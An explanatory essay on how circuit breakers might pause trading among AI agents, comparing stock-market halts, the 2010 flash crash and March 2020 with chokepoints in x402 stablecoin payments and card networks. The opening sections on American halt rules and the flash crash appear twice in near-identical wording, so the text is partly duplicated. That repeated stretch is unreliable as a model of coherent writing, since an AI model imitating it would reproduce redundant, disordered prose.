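# Where a circuit breaker could sit in decentralized economies of AI agents

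## How does a stock-market halt work, and what does it depend on?

A circuit breaker is a rule or power that temporarily stops activity across a system when a specified warning sign appears. Stock exchanges have the best-known ones, which halt trading when prices fall too far in a day. American exchanges adopted theirs in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987.

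An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling an online service or paying for one. Agents can also trade with one another, and if a fault or a fraud spread among them, somebody might want to pause the trading. But agents have no exchange. They trade through payment systems, companies that serve AI models, cloud hosts, directories and communication protocols, all with different owners, so a halt would have to act on one or more of those. A chokepoint is a service that much activity must pass through and whose operator can refuse to carry it. Stock markets have been halting trade at chokepoints for more than thirty years.

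### The American rules

The market-wide rule halts trading when the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. According to the official investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7 per cent (Level 1) stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent (Level 2) stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. until the market closes at 4 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day.

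The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how a halt works. Before the market opens, a securities information processor (a shared service that gathers prices and trades from the exchanges and republishes them) calculates the three S&P 500 values that would trigger a halt. From 9:30 a.m. it reads a new value of the index every second. If the index crosses a trigger, the processor publishes a breach message. Each company's primary listing exchange then sends a halt message for every share it lists, and the processors pass those messages on to all subscribers. Fifteen minutes later the listing exchanges send resume messages and reopen their shares by auction. In practice, other venues wait until the listing exchange has reopened a share before trading it. Nobody has to decide on the day whether to halt trading, because the exchanges decided that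 when they wrote the rule.

Single shares have a gentler mechanism, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). It forbids trades outside a price band around a reference price, which is the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*, the band is 5 per cent either way for the large companies in the plan's first tier and 10 per cent for the rest. A first-tier share with a reference price of $25.00 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Most of the time, the band only blocks trades at absurd prices, and other trading continues. But if the lowest offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, and the orders at that limit are still there 15 seconds later, the listing exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes. The LULD Plan allows it to extend the pause by another five.

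### Why traders obey

A lot of American share trading happens off exchanges, with brokers filling many of their customers' orders themselves. A halt that bound only the exchanges would shift more trading to these brokers. *6121. Trading Halts Due to Extraordinary Market Volatility*, a rule from FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, prevents this by requiring member firms to stop quoting and trading listed shares off-exchange as soon as a market-wide halt becomes public. FINRA's *6120. Trading Halts* requires the same for a single stock whenever its listing exchange declares a regulatory halt.

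Halts came to cover more of the market in stages. FINRA began applying single-share pauses to off-exchange trading only on 10 June 2010 (*Regulatory Notice 10-30*, 2010). A year later, it proposed extending the market-wide halt to unlisted shares (*Proposed Rule Change to Update Rule 6121*, 2011).

So a halt depends on licensed intermediaries at least as much as on exchanges. An ordinary investor has no duty to respect a halt and may never hear of it. He stops trading because his broker stops, and the broker stops because it could otherwise lose its licence. The authorities need to know who the brokers are and reach them quickly, which is easier than reaching every shareholder because there are far fewer brokers.

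The halt also depends on a danger sign that everybody accepts. The stock market uses the S&P 500, which a private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates at three data centres. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group considered about eight alternatives and kept the S&P 500, but warned that the calculation was a single point of failure and asked for an independent second one. Even with an agreed index, the exchanges have set the triggers by trial and error. The 1988 triggers, fixed in index points, equalled falls of about 12 and 19 per cent. The exchanges moved them to about 5.4 and 8.5 per cent in 1997, to 10, 20 and 30 per cent in 1998, and to today's levels in 2012. Agents have no such index, and no history of bad days to use in setting a trigger.

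### Five seconds in Chicago

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. The US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reported their joint official inquiry in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Its summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

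At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a target rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the four and a half minutes to 2:45:27 the E-mini lost more than 5 per cent, and the buy orders waiting in the market shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

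At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused the contract for five seconds. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute (IFM 2011, a study from a financial-markets institute). Buyers came back, and when trading resumed at 2:45:33 prices steadied and then rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The pause left the seller in the market but gave everyone else time to place buy orders.

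Shares fared much worse that afternoon. The SEC's chairman told a Senate subcommittee that the Dow fell 9.16 per cent at its lowest, short of the 10 per cent that would then have halted the whole market (Schapiro, 2010, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*). The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual shares that had moved too far, so that its market makers could look for buyers, but other venues carried on at full speed. Some observers thought the slowdown sent orders to the faster venues, while others thought it attracted buyers. Schapiro left the question open. Meanwhile, Nasdaq had stopped taking account of quotes from NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, under a rule meant for technical failures, though NYSE Arca denied having had one.

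Many trading firms also had their own pauses, each with a different threshold, and these were triggered at about 2:45. Some firms resumed trading cautiously, and a significant number left the market altogether. There were then almost no buyers for sell orders. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from earlier prices, some at a penny and some at $100,000, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. Much of this disruption happened after the futures market had begun to recover.

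I think a five-second pause is too little evidence to conclude firmly that shared pauses help a market and uncoordinated ones hurt it, although the regulators came close to saying so.

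## How does a stock-market halt work, and what does it depend on?

A circuit breaker is a rule or power that temporarily stops activity across a system when a stated danger sign appears. The best-known ones belong to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too far in a day. American exchanges adopted theirs in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 per cent on 19 October 1987.

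An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling an online service or paying for one. Agents can also trade with one another, and if a fault or a fraud spread among them, somebody might want to halt the trading temporarily, as a stock exchange can. But agents have no exchange. Their dealings run over payment systems, companies that serve AI models, cloud hosts, directories and communication protocols, all with different owners, so a halt would have to act on one or more of those. A chokepoint is a service that much activity must pass through and whose operator can refuse to carry it. Stock markets have more than thirty years of experience with stopping trade at chokepoints.

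### The American rules

The market-wide rule is based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. According to the official investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close (Level 1), and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13 per cent (Level 2). Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. until the 4 p.m. close. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day.

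The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how a market-wide trading halt works. Before the market opens, a securities information processor (a shared service that gathers prices and trades from the exchanges and republishes them) calculates the three S&P 500 values that would trigger a halt. From 9:30 a.m. it reads a new value of the index every second. If the index crosses a trigger, the processor publishes a breach message. Each company's primary listing exchange then sends a halt message for every share it lists, and the processors pass those messages on to all subscribers. Fifteen minutes later the listing exchanges send resume messages and reopen their shares by auction. In practice, other venues wait until the listing exchange has reopened a share before they resume trading it. No one has to decide on the day whether to halt trading, because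 the exchanges set the conditions in advance when they wrote the rule.

Single shares have a gentler mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). It sets a price band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and forbids trades outside the band. For shares above $3, the band is 5 per cent either way for the large companies in the LULD Plan's first tier and 10 per cent for the rest, according to the *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from Cboe, an exchange operator. A first-tier share with a reference price of $25.00 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, a 15-second clock starts. If the orders at the limit are still there when it runs out, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five under the LULD Plan. Most of the time, the band only blocks trades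 at extreme prices, and other trading continues.

### Why traders obey

A lot of American share trading takes place off exchanges, with brokers filling many of their customers' orders themselves. A halt that bound only the exchanges would shift more trading to those brokers. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, has a rule to prevent this. Its *6121. Trading Halts Due to Extraordinary Market Volatility* requires member firms to stop quoting and trading listed shares off-exchange as soon as a market-wide halt becomes public. FINRA's *6120. Trading Halts* requires the same for a single share whenever its listing exchange declares a regulatory halt.

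FINRA did not begin applying single-share pauses to off-exchange trading until 10 June 2010 (*Regulatory Notice 10-30*, 2010). In 2011, it proposed extending the market-wide halt to unlisted shares as well (*Proposed Rule Change to Update Rule 6121*, 2011).

A stock-market halt depends on licensed brokers at least as much as on exchanges. Ordinary investors may never hear of a halt. They stop trading because their brokers stop, and the brokers stop because they would otherwise risk their licences. The authorities need to know who the brokers are and reach them quickly, and there are far fewer brokers than shareholders.

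The halt also needs a danger sign that everybody accepts. The stock market uses a single index, the S&P 500, which a private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates at three data centres. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group compared it with eight alternatives and kept it, but warned that the calculation was a single point of failure and asked for a second, independent calculation. Even with an agreed number, the exchanges found their triggers by trial and error. In 1988 they set them in index points, equal to falls of about 12 and 19 per cent. They moved them to about 5.4 and 8.5 per cent in 1997, to 10, 20 and 30 per cent in 1998, and to today's levels in 2012. Agents have no such index, and no history of bad days to use in setting triggers.

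### Five seconds in Chicago

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes, in what traders call the flash crash. The CFTC and SEC, the federal regulators of futures and securities, jointly published the official inquiry, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Its summary, which appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins with the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

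At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought the contracts and then traded them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In the four and a half minutes to 2:45:27, the E-mini lost more than 5 per cent, and the buy orders waiting in the market fell to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

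At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused the contract for five seconds. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute (IFM 2011, a study from a financial-markets institute). Buyers came back, and when trading resumed at 2:45:33 prices steadied and then rose, even though the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51. The pause had given other traders time to place buy orders.

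The stock market fared much worse that afternoon. The Dow fell by as much as 9.16 per cent, short of the 10 per cent that would then have halted the whole market, as the SEC's chairman told a Senate subcommittee (Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, gives the sequence of events). The New York Stock Exchange did slow trading in individual shares that had moved too far, so that its market makers could look for buyers, but other venues carried on at full speed. Some observers thought the slowdown sent orders to the faster venues, while others thought it attracted buyers. Schapiro did not settle the question. Meanwhile, Nasdaq had stopped taking account of quotes from NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, under a rule meant for technical failures, though NYSE Arca denied having had one.

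Many trading firms also had their own pauses, with different thresholds, which were triggered at about 2:45. Some firms returned cautiously, and a significant number left the market altogether. There were then almost no buy orders to match the sell orders. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their levels minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the close. Much of this happened after the futures market had already started to recover.

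The regulators came close to concluding that a shared pause helps a market recover and that scattered pauses do harm. The evidence that a shared pause helps is weak, because it comes from one five-second pause, and prices often rebound after a safeguard that triggers only at extreme lows, whatever the safeguard does. The evidence that scattered pauses do harm seems stronger, since the inquiry had interviews with the firms that withdrew. The exchanges acted on that finding within weeks by starting a pilot of coordinated pauses in single shares. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) recounts how the price bands later replaced the pilot.

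### Four halts in March 2020

The S&P 500 did not reach any of the 2012 triggers for eight years. Then, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, it reached Level 1 four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt triggered (Eastern Time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
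| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts worked mechanically. They stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options, according to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group. On 16 March the circuit breaker tripped one second after the opening bell, before most of the large companies had held their opening auctions.

The weak point was the link between the stock exchanges and CME, the Chicago futures exchange, even though both sides were regulated and had prepared for halts for decades. CME did not subscribe to the data feed that carried the halt messages, so its staff listened in on a conference call with the stock exchanges and stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and roughly 4,400 futures and options contracts traded during these delays over the four halts.

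It is harder to tell whether the halts calmed anybody, because nobody can observe March 2020 without them. The working group found that prices were less volatile once trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had helped and done no harm. But the index fell to new lows after each halt, and the group was made up of the exchanges, with advisers from large trading firms and asset managers. WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, also judged the halts favourably after its own study of trades and quotes. Outside the industry, Moise (2023) describes earlier research on the benefits of circuit breakers as conflicting.

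### The magnet effect

An old objection to circuit breakers is that they may cause the panic they are meant to stop. If traders expect a halt, they have a reason to sell before it happens, and their selling pushes prices closer to the level that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's market-wide breaker, introduced in January 2016 and withdrawn within days, is the usual example of a breaker that may have intensified selling. An American advisory subcommittee, quoted by the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, saw some evidence that selling there increased as prices neared the 7 per cent band, because traders wanted to get their orders in before the market closed. Something similar may have happened during the first American halt, on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. with the Dow down 4.54 per cent and resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow had hit the second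 trigger, about 7 per cent down, and the market closed for the rest of the day. The industry afterwards considered the two triggers too low and too close together, and thought the prospect of a full closure may have added to the selling.

Evidence from March 2020 mostly suggests that the prospect of a halt did not pull prices towards the threshold. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent and recovered before reaching the 7 per cent threshold. On 16 March it fell 12.18 per cent without reaching the next threshold, at 13 per cent. WFE found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noticed that the falls seemed to speed up towards the threshold, but this is weak evidence because a halt happens only on days when prices keep falling. Defenders of the halts also disagree about which price movements are reassuring. The New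 York Stock Exchange, quoted by the MIT centre, was reassured that prices settled near 7 per cent on three of the four days, while the working group was reassured that prices moved well past it.

The length of the threatened halt probably matters more than its existence. A seller loses little by waiting fifteen minutes but a lot by being locked in overnight, and both the 1997 and the Chinese cases involved a closure. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent trigger, which ends trading for the day, and the market has not come near that trigger since 2012. AI agents that could read a published trigger and act on it within milliseconds might be more prone than people to sell before a halt, but that is a guess.

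### Yardsticks for comparing halts

Comparing a stock exchange with a payment network or a cloud host requires some common terms. Coverage is the share of activity, by count or by value, that a chokepoint can stop. It is nearly complete for listed American shares in regular hours, but *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, notes that the coordinated rules do not apply before the open or in extended hours. Escape is activity that continues during a halt because it never used the chokepoint or has moved away from it. The 4,400 contracts in Chicago are a small, measured example of escape.

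Selectivity is how well a halt can stop the dangerous activity and leave the rest running. A market-wide halt is not selective at all. Pauses in single shares are fairly selective, but less so in a crisis. In March 2020 they affected over 28 per cent of the shares on the two main exchanges, compared with 1.4 per cent in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

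Authority means who may order a halt and what obliges others to obey. Both are harder to settle when the operators are rivals with no common regulator. Ease of restart is how quickly and safely normal activity can return. In March 2020, every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, which depended on practice. The information processors run four halt tests a year, and a New York Stock Exchange proposal that the SEC reviewed in 2022 would require members who take part in the tests to report any failure to process the halt messages.

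Latency is the time from the first sign of trouble until the halt takes effect. It has four parts: detection, decision, execution and spread to everyone who must comply. For American shares, detecting a breach takes about a second and the decision takes no time. Spread was the slow part, taking a minute, but only because of the phone call.

A fault can spread much further if the halt is slow. Suppose a faulty instruction passes from agent to agent, and the number of affected agents doubles every 10 minutes (an assumption for illustration). After *t* minutes the number has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/10). If the halt takes one minute, the number is 7 per cent larger than it was at the first sign of the fault. If it takes 15 minutes, the number is 2.8 times as large. After an hour it is 64 times as large, and after two hours 4,096 times, if there are still that many agents left to affect.

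The same arithmetic shows how long a halt delays the fault when some agents escape it. If the halt comes after an hour and stops 90 per cent of the affected agents, while the other 10 per cent keep spreading the fault at the old rate, the fault returns to its full 64-fold level in about 33 minutes. With 50 per cent coverage this takes 10 minutes, and with 99 per cent a little over an hour.

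## What does a purchase between two AI agents pass through?

Suppose a small firm uses agent A to write market reports. A's program runs on a rented server, and its decisions come from an AI model that it reaches over the internet through a model provider (a company that runs a model and sells access to it). A needs freight prices, which another firm's agent, B, sells for a tenth of a cent. Both agents use x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed so that software could pay without an account or a card.

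### From request to delivery

Agent A first has to find agent B. Coinbase runs a catalogue of x402 sellers called the Bazaar, which *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard place for sellers to register. A picks B's listing and sends a request to the web address in it.

B's server replies with "402 Payment Required", a web status code that was almost unused until x402. The reply includes the price, the token B accepts, the blockchain to use and B's address on it. The token is nearly always USDC, a stablecoin from the company Circle. A stablecoin is a blockchain token, usually issued by a company, that is meant to keep the same value as a currency, usually the dollar.

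A signs an authorisation, a short message that permits one transfer of a stated sum from A's address to B's within a stated time. Signing it does not move any money. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample authorisation for 0.001 USDC that stays valid for 106 seconds. A then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.

B passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that handles blockchain payments for sellers. The facilitator checks the signature, the amount and the recipient, and returns the result to B. B prepares the price data and asks the facilitator to settle the payment. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain (in this case Base, which Coinbase built) and pays the network fee. USDC's smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds and moves tokens by fixed rules, transfers the tenth of a cent,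 and B sends A the price data. The whole exchange takes about a second, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026).

| Step | Operator | Could it refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A decides what to do | Model provider | Yes, by declining A's requests |
| A's program runs | Cloud host | Yes, by stopping the server |
| A looks up B | Directory operator, such as Coinbase | Yes, by removing B's listing, but A needs no directory if it already has B's address |
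| B quotes a price | B's owner and B's cloud host | Yes |
| A signs the authorisation | A's owner, or a wallet company that holds the key | A wallet company could; if A holds its own key, no outsider could |
| The payment is checked and submitted | Facilitator | Yes, but B could turn to another one |
| The blockchain records the payment | For Base, Coinbase | Yes, at least for a time |
| USDC moves | Circle, through its smart contract | Yes, by freezing an address |
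| B delivers the data | B's owner | Yes |

Card payments also separate the check from the transfer, as Wang and colleagues point out. But a bank's approval gives the merchant some assurance of being paid, and a cardholder can dispute the charge afterwards. An x402 payment gives no such assurance before it settles and is effectively irreversible afterwards. Stock exchanges cancelled trades after the flash crash, but nobody could cancel settled x402 payments, so a halt would have to stop bad payments before they settled.

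The effect of a halt also depends on whether the facilitator stops checking payments or stops settling them. If it stops checking them, B does no work and A pays nothing. If it checks them but doesn't settle them, some sellers will already have handed over the goods. Wang and colleagues found that an early version of Coinbase's software kit for sellers released the data as soon as the check succeeded. If settlement were halted, sellers using that version would keep releasing data without being paid.

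A halt would cause payments in progress to expire. Many facilitators accept authorisations with only three to seven seconds left. A stock order can stay open through a fifteen-minute halt, but A would have to sign a new authorisation when trading resumed. Agents that retry automatically might all do so at once, which could make the restart harder to manage than the halt.

No person has approved any step along the way, but the firm that owns A can add its own check before A pays. HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a check in which a service from the company t54 scores each seller, and ordinary code blocks the payment if the score is too low. The AI model cannot override the block, and a spending limit applies to each session. A check like this could in principle also enforce a halt, but only for firms that had installed it.

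### Specifications and services

x402 is a specification, a published set of rules for which messages to send and what to put in them. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that writes and audits smart-contract code, the Linux Foundation now governs it. The foundation can change the rules in future versions, but A's payment does not pass through any computer that it runs. To stop the payment, an authority would have to approach Coinbase as the operator of a facilitator, a catalogue and a blockchain. Coinbase's authorship of x402 would be no help.

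The same goes for the other protocols that A might use. MCP (Model Context Protocol), which came from the AI company Anthropic, gives agents a standard way to discover and use tools (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Web4 Agent Economy*). A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google introduced, covers messages between agents, so A could use it to give B a task and follow its progress. Neither protocol has a central exchange that carries everybody's messages, but each tool server and each agent has an operator that can refuse requests.

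Agent registries are directories that list agents with their identities, abilities, addresses and sometimes their standing. ERC-8004 is a specification for registries that keep these entries on blockchains. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 registered identities on 26 blockchains in August 2026, but registration is a poor measure of use. For example, BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of the identities but 2 per cent of the reputation records.

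*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a post from the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, describes three more payment protocols alongside x402. Google's AP2 is a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets a person buy from a merchant inside a conversation with an AI assistant. Like x402, MPP, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, is for payments between machines.

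Unlike x402, MPP lets an agent approve a spending limit once and then make many small payments without recording each one on a blockchain, according to the data company Dune. A halt that acted on the blockchain could stop new sessions from opening but would miss the small payments inside sessions already open.

MPP also works with both stablecoins and ordinary money. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* notes that several card-based protocols are adding stablecoins and predicts that many tasks will use both. Visa has an interest in that outcome, but if the prediction is right, an agent whose stablecoin payments stopped could often pay by card instead.

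### Counting the purchases

*Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, another blockchain-analysis company, counted about 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base by the end of September 2026. Other published counts cover different periods and blockchains, but those differences don't fully explain why the counts disagree.

| Count | Where and when | Payments | Value |
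|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same period | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge, for TRM Labs | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis, in Ishtiaque | Base, to the end of September 2026 | 138.5 million | not given |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
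| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Much of the disagreement comes from how analysts identify x402 payments. The request and the 402 reply travel over the ordinary web and are not recorded on the blockchain. The blockchain records only a signed USDC transfer, which other businesses also use, so *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats its own measure as an upper bound. Ling and colleagues found $772 million of signed USDC transfers on Base. When they counted only those submitted by a known facilitator, the value fell to $44.1 million, although the number of payments hardly changed. Bitquery did not apply that filter, and about 88 per cent of the $2.59 billion it counted went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents.

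The Chainalysis figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million up to 23 June, and Jin and colleagues counted another 11.6 million in the 30 days to early August. Together these make about 148 million by early August, almost two months before the Chainalysis cut-off. Chainalysis presumably used a stricter rule or a shorter list of facilitators.

A second problem is that most of the payments cannot be shown to have gone to an independent seller. Ling and colleagues traced where the buyers' wallets got their money and where the sellers sent the money they received. On Base, 21 per cent of payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64 per cent of payments stayed inside a cluster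 of linked wallets. A company that manages wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern, so these payments need not be fraudulent, but they are not evidence of trade between separate firms.

t54, the company with the seller-scoring service, shows how far apart two descriptions of the same business can be. The post about its service claims more than 20 million transactions initiated by AI agents. Ling and colleagues attribute 29.5 million payments to a cluster around t54 and a related operator, and find that only 0.9 per cent of them reached anyone outside it.

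Inflating the payment count costs the payer almost nothing, because facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $355,583 in fees. They estimate that independent trade on Base was worth between $187,861, the amount shown to have reached a seller in the catalogue, and $20.3 million, the amount they could not prove fictitious.

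Even an independent purchase may not involve an AI, since a simple script can pay in the same way. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Of this, 0.6 per cent passed his strict test for agents and 7.5 per cent passed his loose one, or roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million over some sixteen months. Hodge assumed that an agent shops around and pays varying prices, so his tests would reject an agent that always bought the same thing from the same seller. He acknowledges that this may make the estimate too low.

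A dispute in March 2026 involved the same problems. Bloomberg had reported, using statistics from x402's own website, that automated systems spent $24 million between 5 February and 7 March. Noah Levine, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, replied that the blockchain data showed about $3 million, and less after filtering out wash trading (trading with oneself to inflate the volume). ForkLog's *Bloomberg’s AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* reports the exchange, and the ratio in its title implies a filtered figure of about $1.6 million. In July, OpenZeppelin still gave $24 million as the volume for a recent 30-day period.

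Some of the trade is real. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* mentions Firecrawl, which charges a cent to extract data from a web page, and companies that sell browser sessions and generated images. But the amounts are so small that pausing all of x402 for an hour would delay very little money today. Designing a trigger would be harder, because if a circuit breaker watched the number of payments, three wallets paying themselves could set it off.

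These figures also leave out most of the other ways agents can pay. According to Hodge, x402 is the only one of the four payment protocols whose full volume is visible on blockchains. An agent that pays by card, or uses a service that bills its owner monthly, is not counted, so the figures do not show what share of all agent commerce x402 carries.

### Who carries the payments

A few operators handle most x402 activity. Coinbase's facilitator submitted 64 per cent of the payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, and about 63 per cent of the value. On Solana, a facilitator called Dexter submitted 68 per cent of the payments. PayAI came second on both blockchains, with 17 per cent of payments on Base and 29 per cent on Solana.

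Wang and colleagues found 53,576 sellers in data up to December 2025, and more than 93 per cent of them used only one facilitator. They call this strong lock-in, but it may be weaker than it looks, because a seller reaches its facilitator through a web address in its own software, and that address is easy to change. The figure is probably a good guide to how many sellers would have to stop in the first minutes of a halt, but a much poorer guide to how many would still be stopped after a few days.

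By August 2026 it was no longer clear who the main facilitator on Base was. Bitquery found that twenty wallets submitted nine in ten payments there and that another wallet had funded all twenty in matching instalments, but it could not identify the operator. The address publicly labelled as Coinbase's facilitator had settled nothing on Base in the same period. The twenty wallets might still be Coinbase's, since Ling and colleagues list forty Coinbase addresses on Base. Unlike stockbrokers, facilitators need no licence, and no official register lists them.

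The Bazaar, where A found B, is much less varied than its size suggests. In June 2026 it had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but they led to only 811 payment addresses. Two companies that generate listings from templates had produced 77 per cent of the listings. Only 249 of the addresses had ever earned $10 or more, and about half of the websites still answered with a request for payment.

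The ranking of blockchains changes quickly. Wang and colleagues quote a figure of 97 per cent for Base and Solana's combined share of x402 transactions. In August 2026, Polygon carried 44.5 per cent of the payments on the five blockchains that Bitquery could compare, which did not include Solana. Most of Polygon's share came from 5.7 million one-cent payments, which a few hundred addresses sent to a few dozen others. If those payments stopped or moved to another blockchain, Polygon would lose most of its share.

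The share of payments a circuit breaker covers also depends on whether it is measured by value or by count. Payments of a dollar or more make up 95 per cent of the value that x402 transfers on Base, according to a Chainalysis analysis that the Bitcoin publication TFTC cites, while Bitquery puts the median payment there at $0.006. Halting payments of a dollar or more would therefore stop nearly all the money but leave most purchases like A's untouched. Such a halt would work better against a theft than against a faulty instruction that spreads through cheap requests for data.

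Payments are most concentrated in the choice of token. USDC accounted for 99.6 per cent of the value that Hodge traced across three blockchains, and nearly every seller in the catalogue asks for it. Whichever facilitator and blockchain B chooses, A's tenth of a cent will almost certainly move through a contract that Circle controls.

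## Could card networks and banks pause agents' payments?

If a halt stopped agent A's stablecoin payments, its owner might let it pay by card instead. Card payments would be easier to halt in one respect, because each one needs a bank's permission before it goes through.

### How a card payment gets permission

Suppose A buys a $40 report from an online shop. The shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, the bank or processor that handles its card payments. The acquirer passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which forwards it to the issuer, the bank that gave A's owner the card. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the account has enough money or credit, and that the purchase doesn't look fraudulent. Its answer reaches the shop by the same route, usually within a few seconds. The shop gets the money later, often after a day or more,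 but many shops release the goods as soon as the issuer approves the payment.

Issuers, acquirers and card networks can all stop payments, but their coverage differs. An issuer can decline payments from its own cards at any shop. An acquirer can refuse any card, but only at the shops it serves. A network can refuse every card that carries its brand, which gives it by far the widest coverage. However, an agent with both a Visa card and a Mastercard could switch to the other card if one network refused its payments.

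A halt on card payments would take effect almost immediately. Shops ask permission for every payment, so the next request would fail without the card network having to tell anybody to stop, as the stock exchanges had to in March 2020. Nearly all the delay would come from noticing the trouble and deciding to act.

A bank would have to actively decline payments, though, rather than just switch its systems off. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) provide for stand-in processing, in which the network responds on behalf of an issuer that can't. If a bank went offline to stop a wave of bad purchases, the network might keep approving some of them. The same rules provide for reversals, which can cancel a transaction or turn an approval into a decline. A card halt, unlike a halt on x402, could therefore undo some payments from the minutes before it began.

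### A label for agents

An issuer can pause agents' payments only if it can recognise them. If A types its owner's card number into a checkout page, the bank receives the same request as if the owner had typed it. Visa and Mastercard now offer agents a different way to pay, based on tokens. A payment token is a substitute card number that works only under set conditions, such as for one device or one company. (It has nothing to do with the tokens on blockchains.)

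An agent provider, the company that offers the agent to users, must first register with Visa's Agent Registry Service, according to Visa's developer guide. This lets Visa check the agent's signature when the agent asks for payment details. Visa must also approve each provider before the provider moves from testing to live payments. When a user adds a card, Visa issues a token for that agent and records the company requesting the token as the type "AI_AGENT". The user normally also sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key that confirms the user's identity from a particular device.

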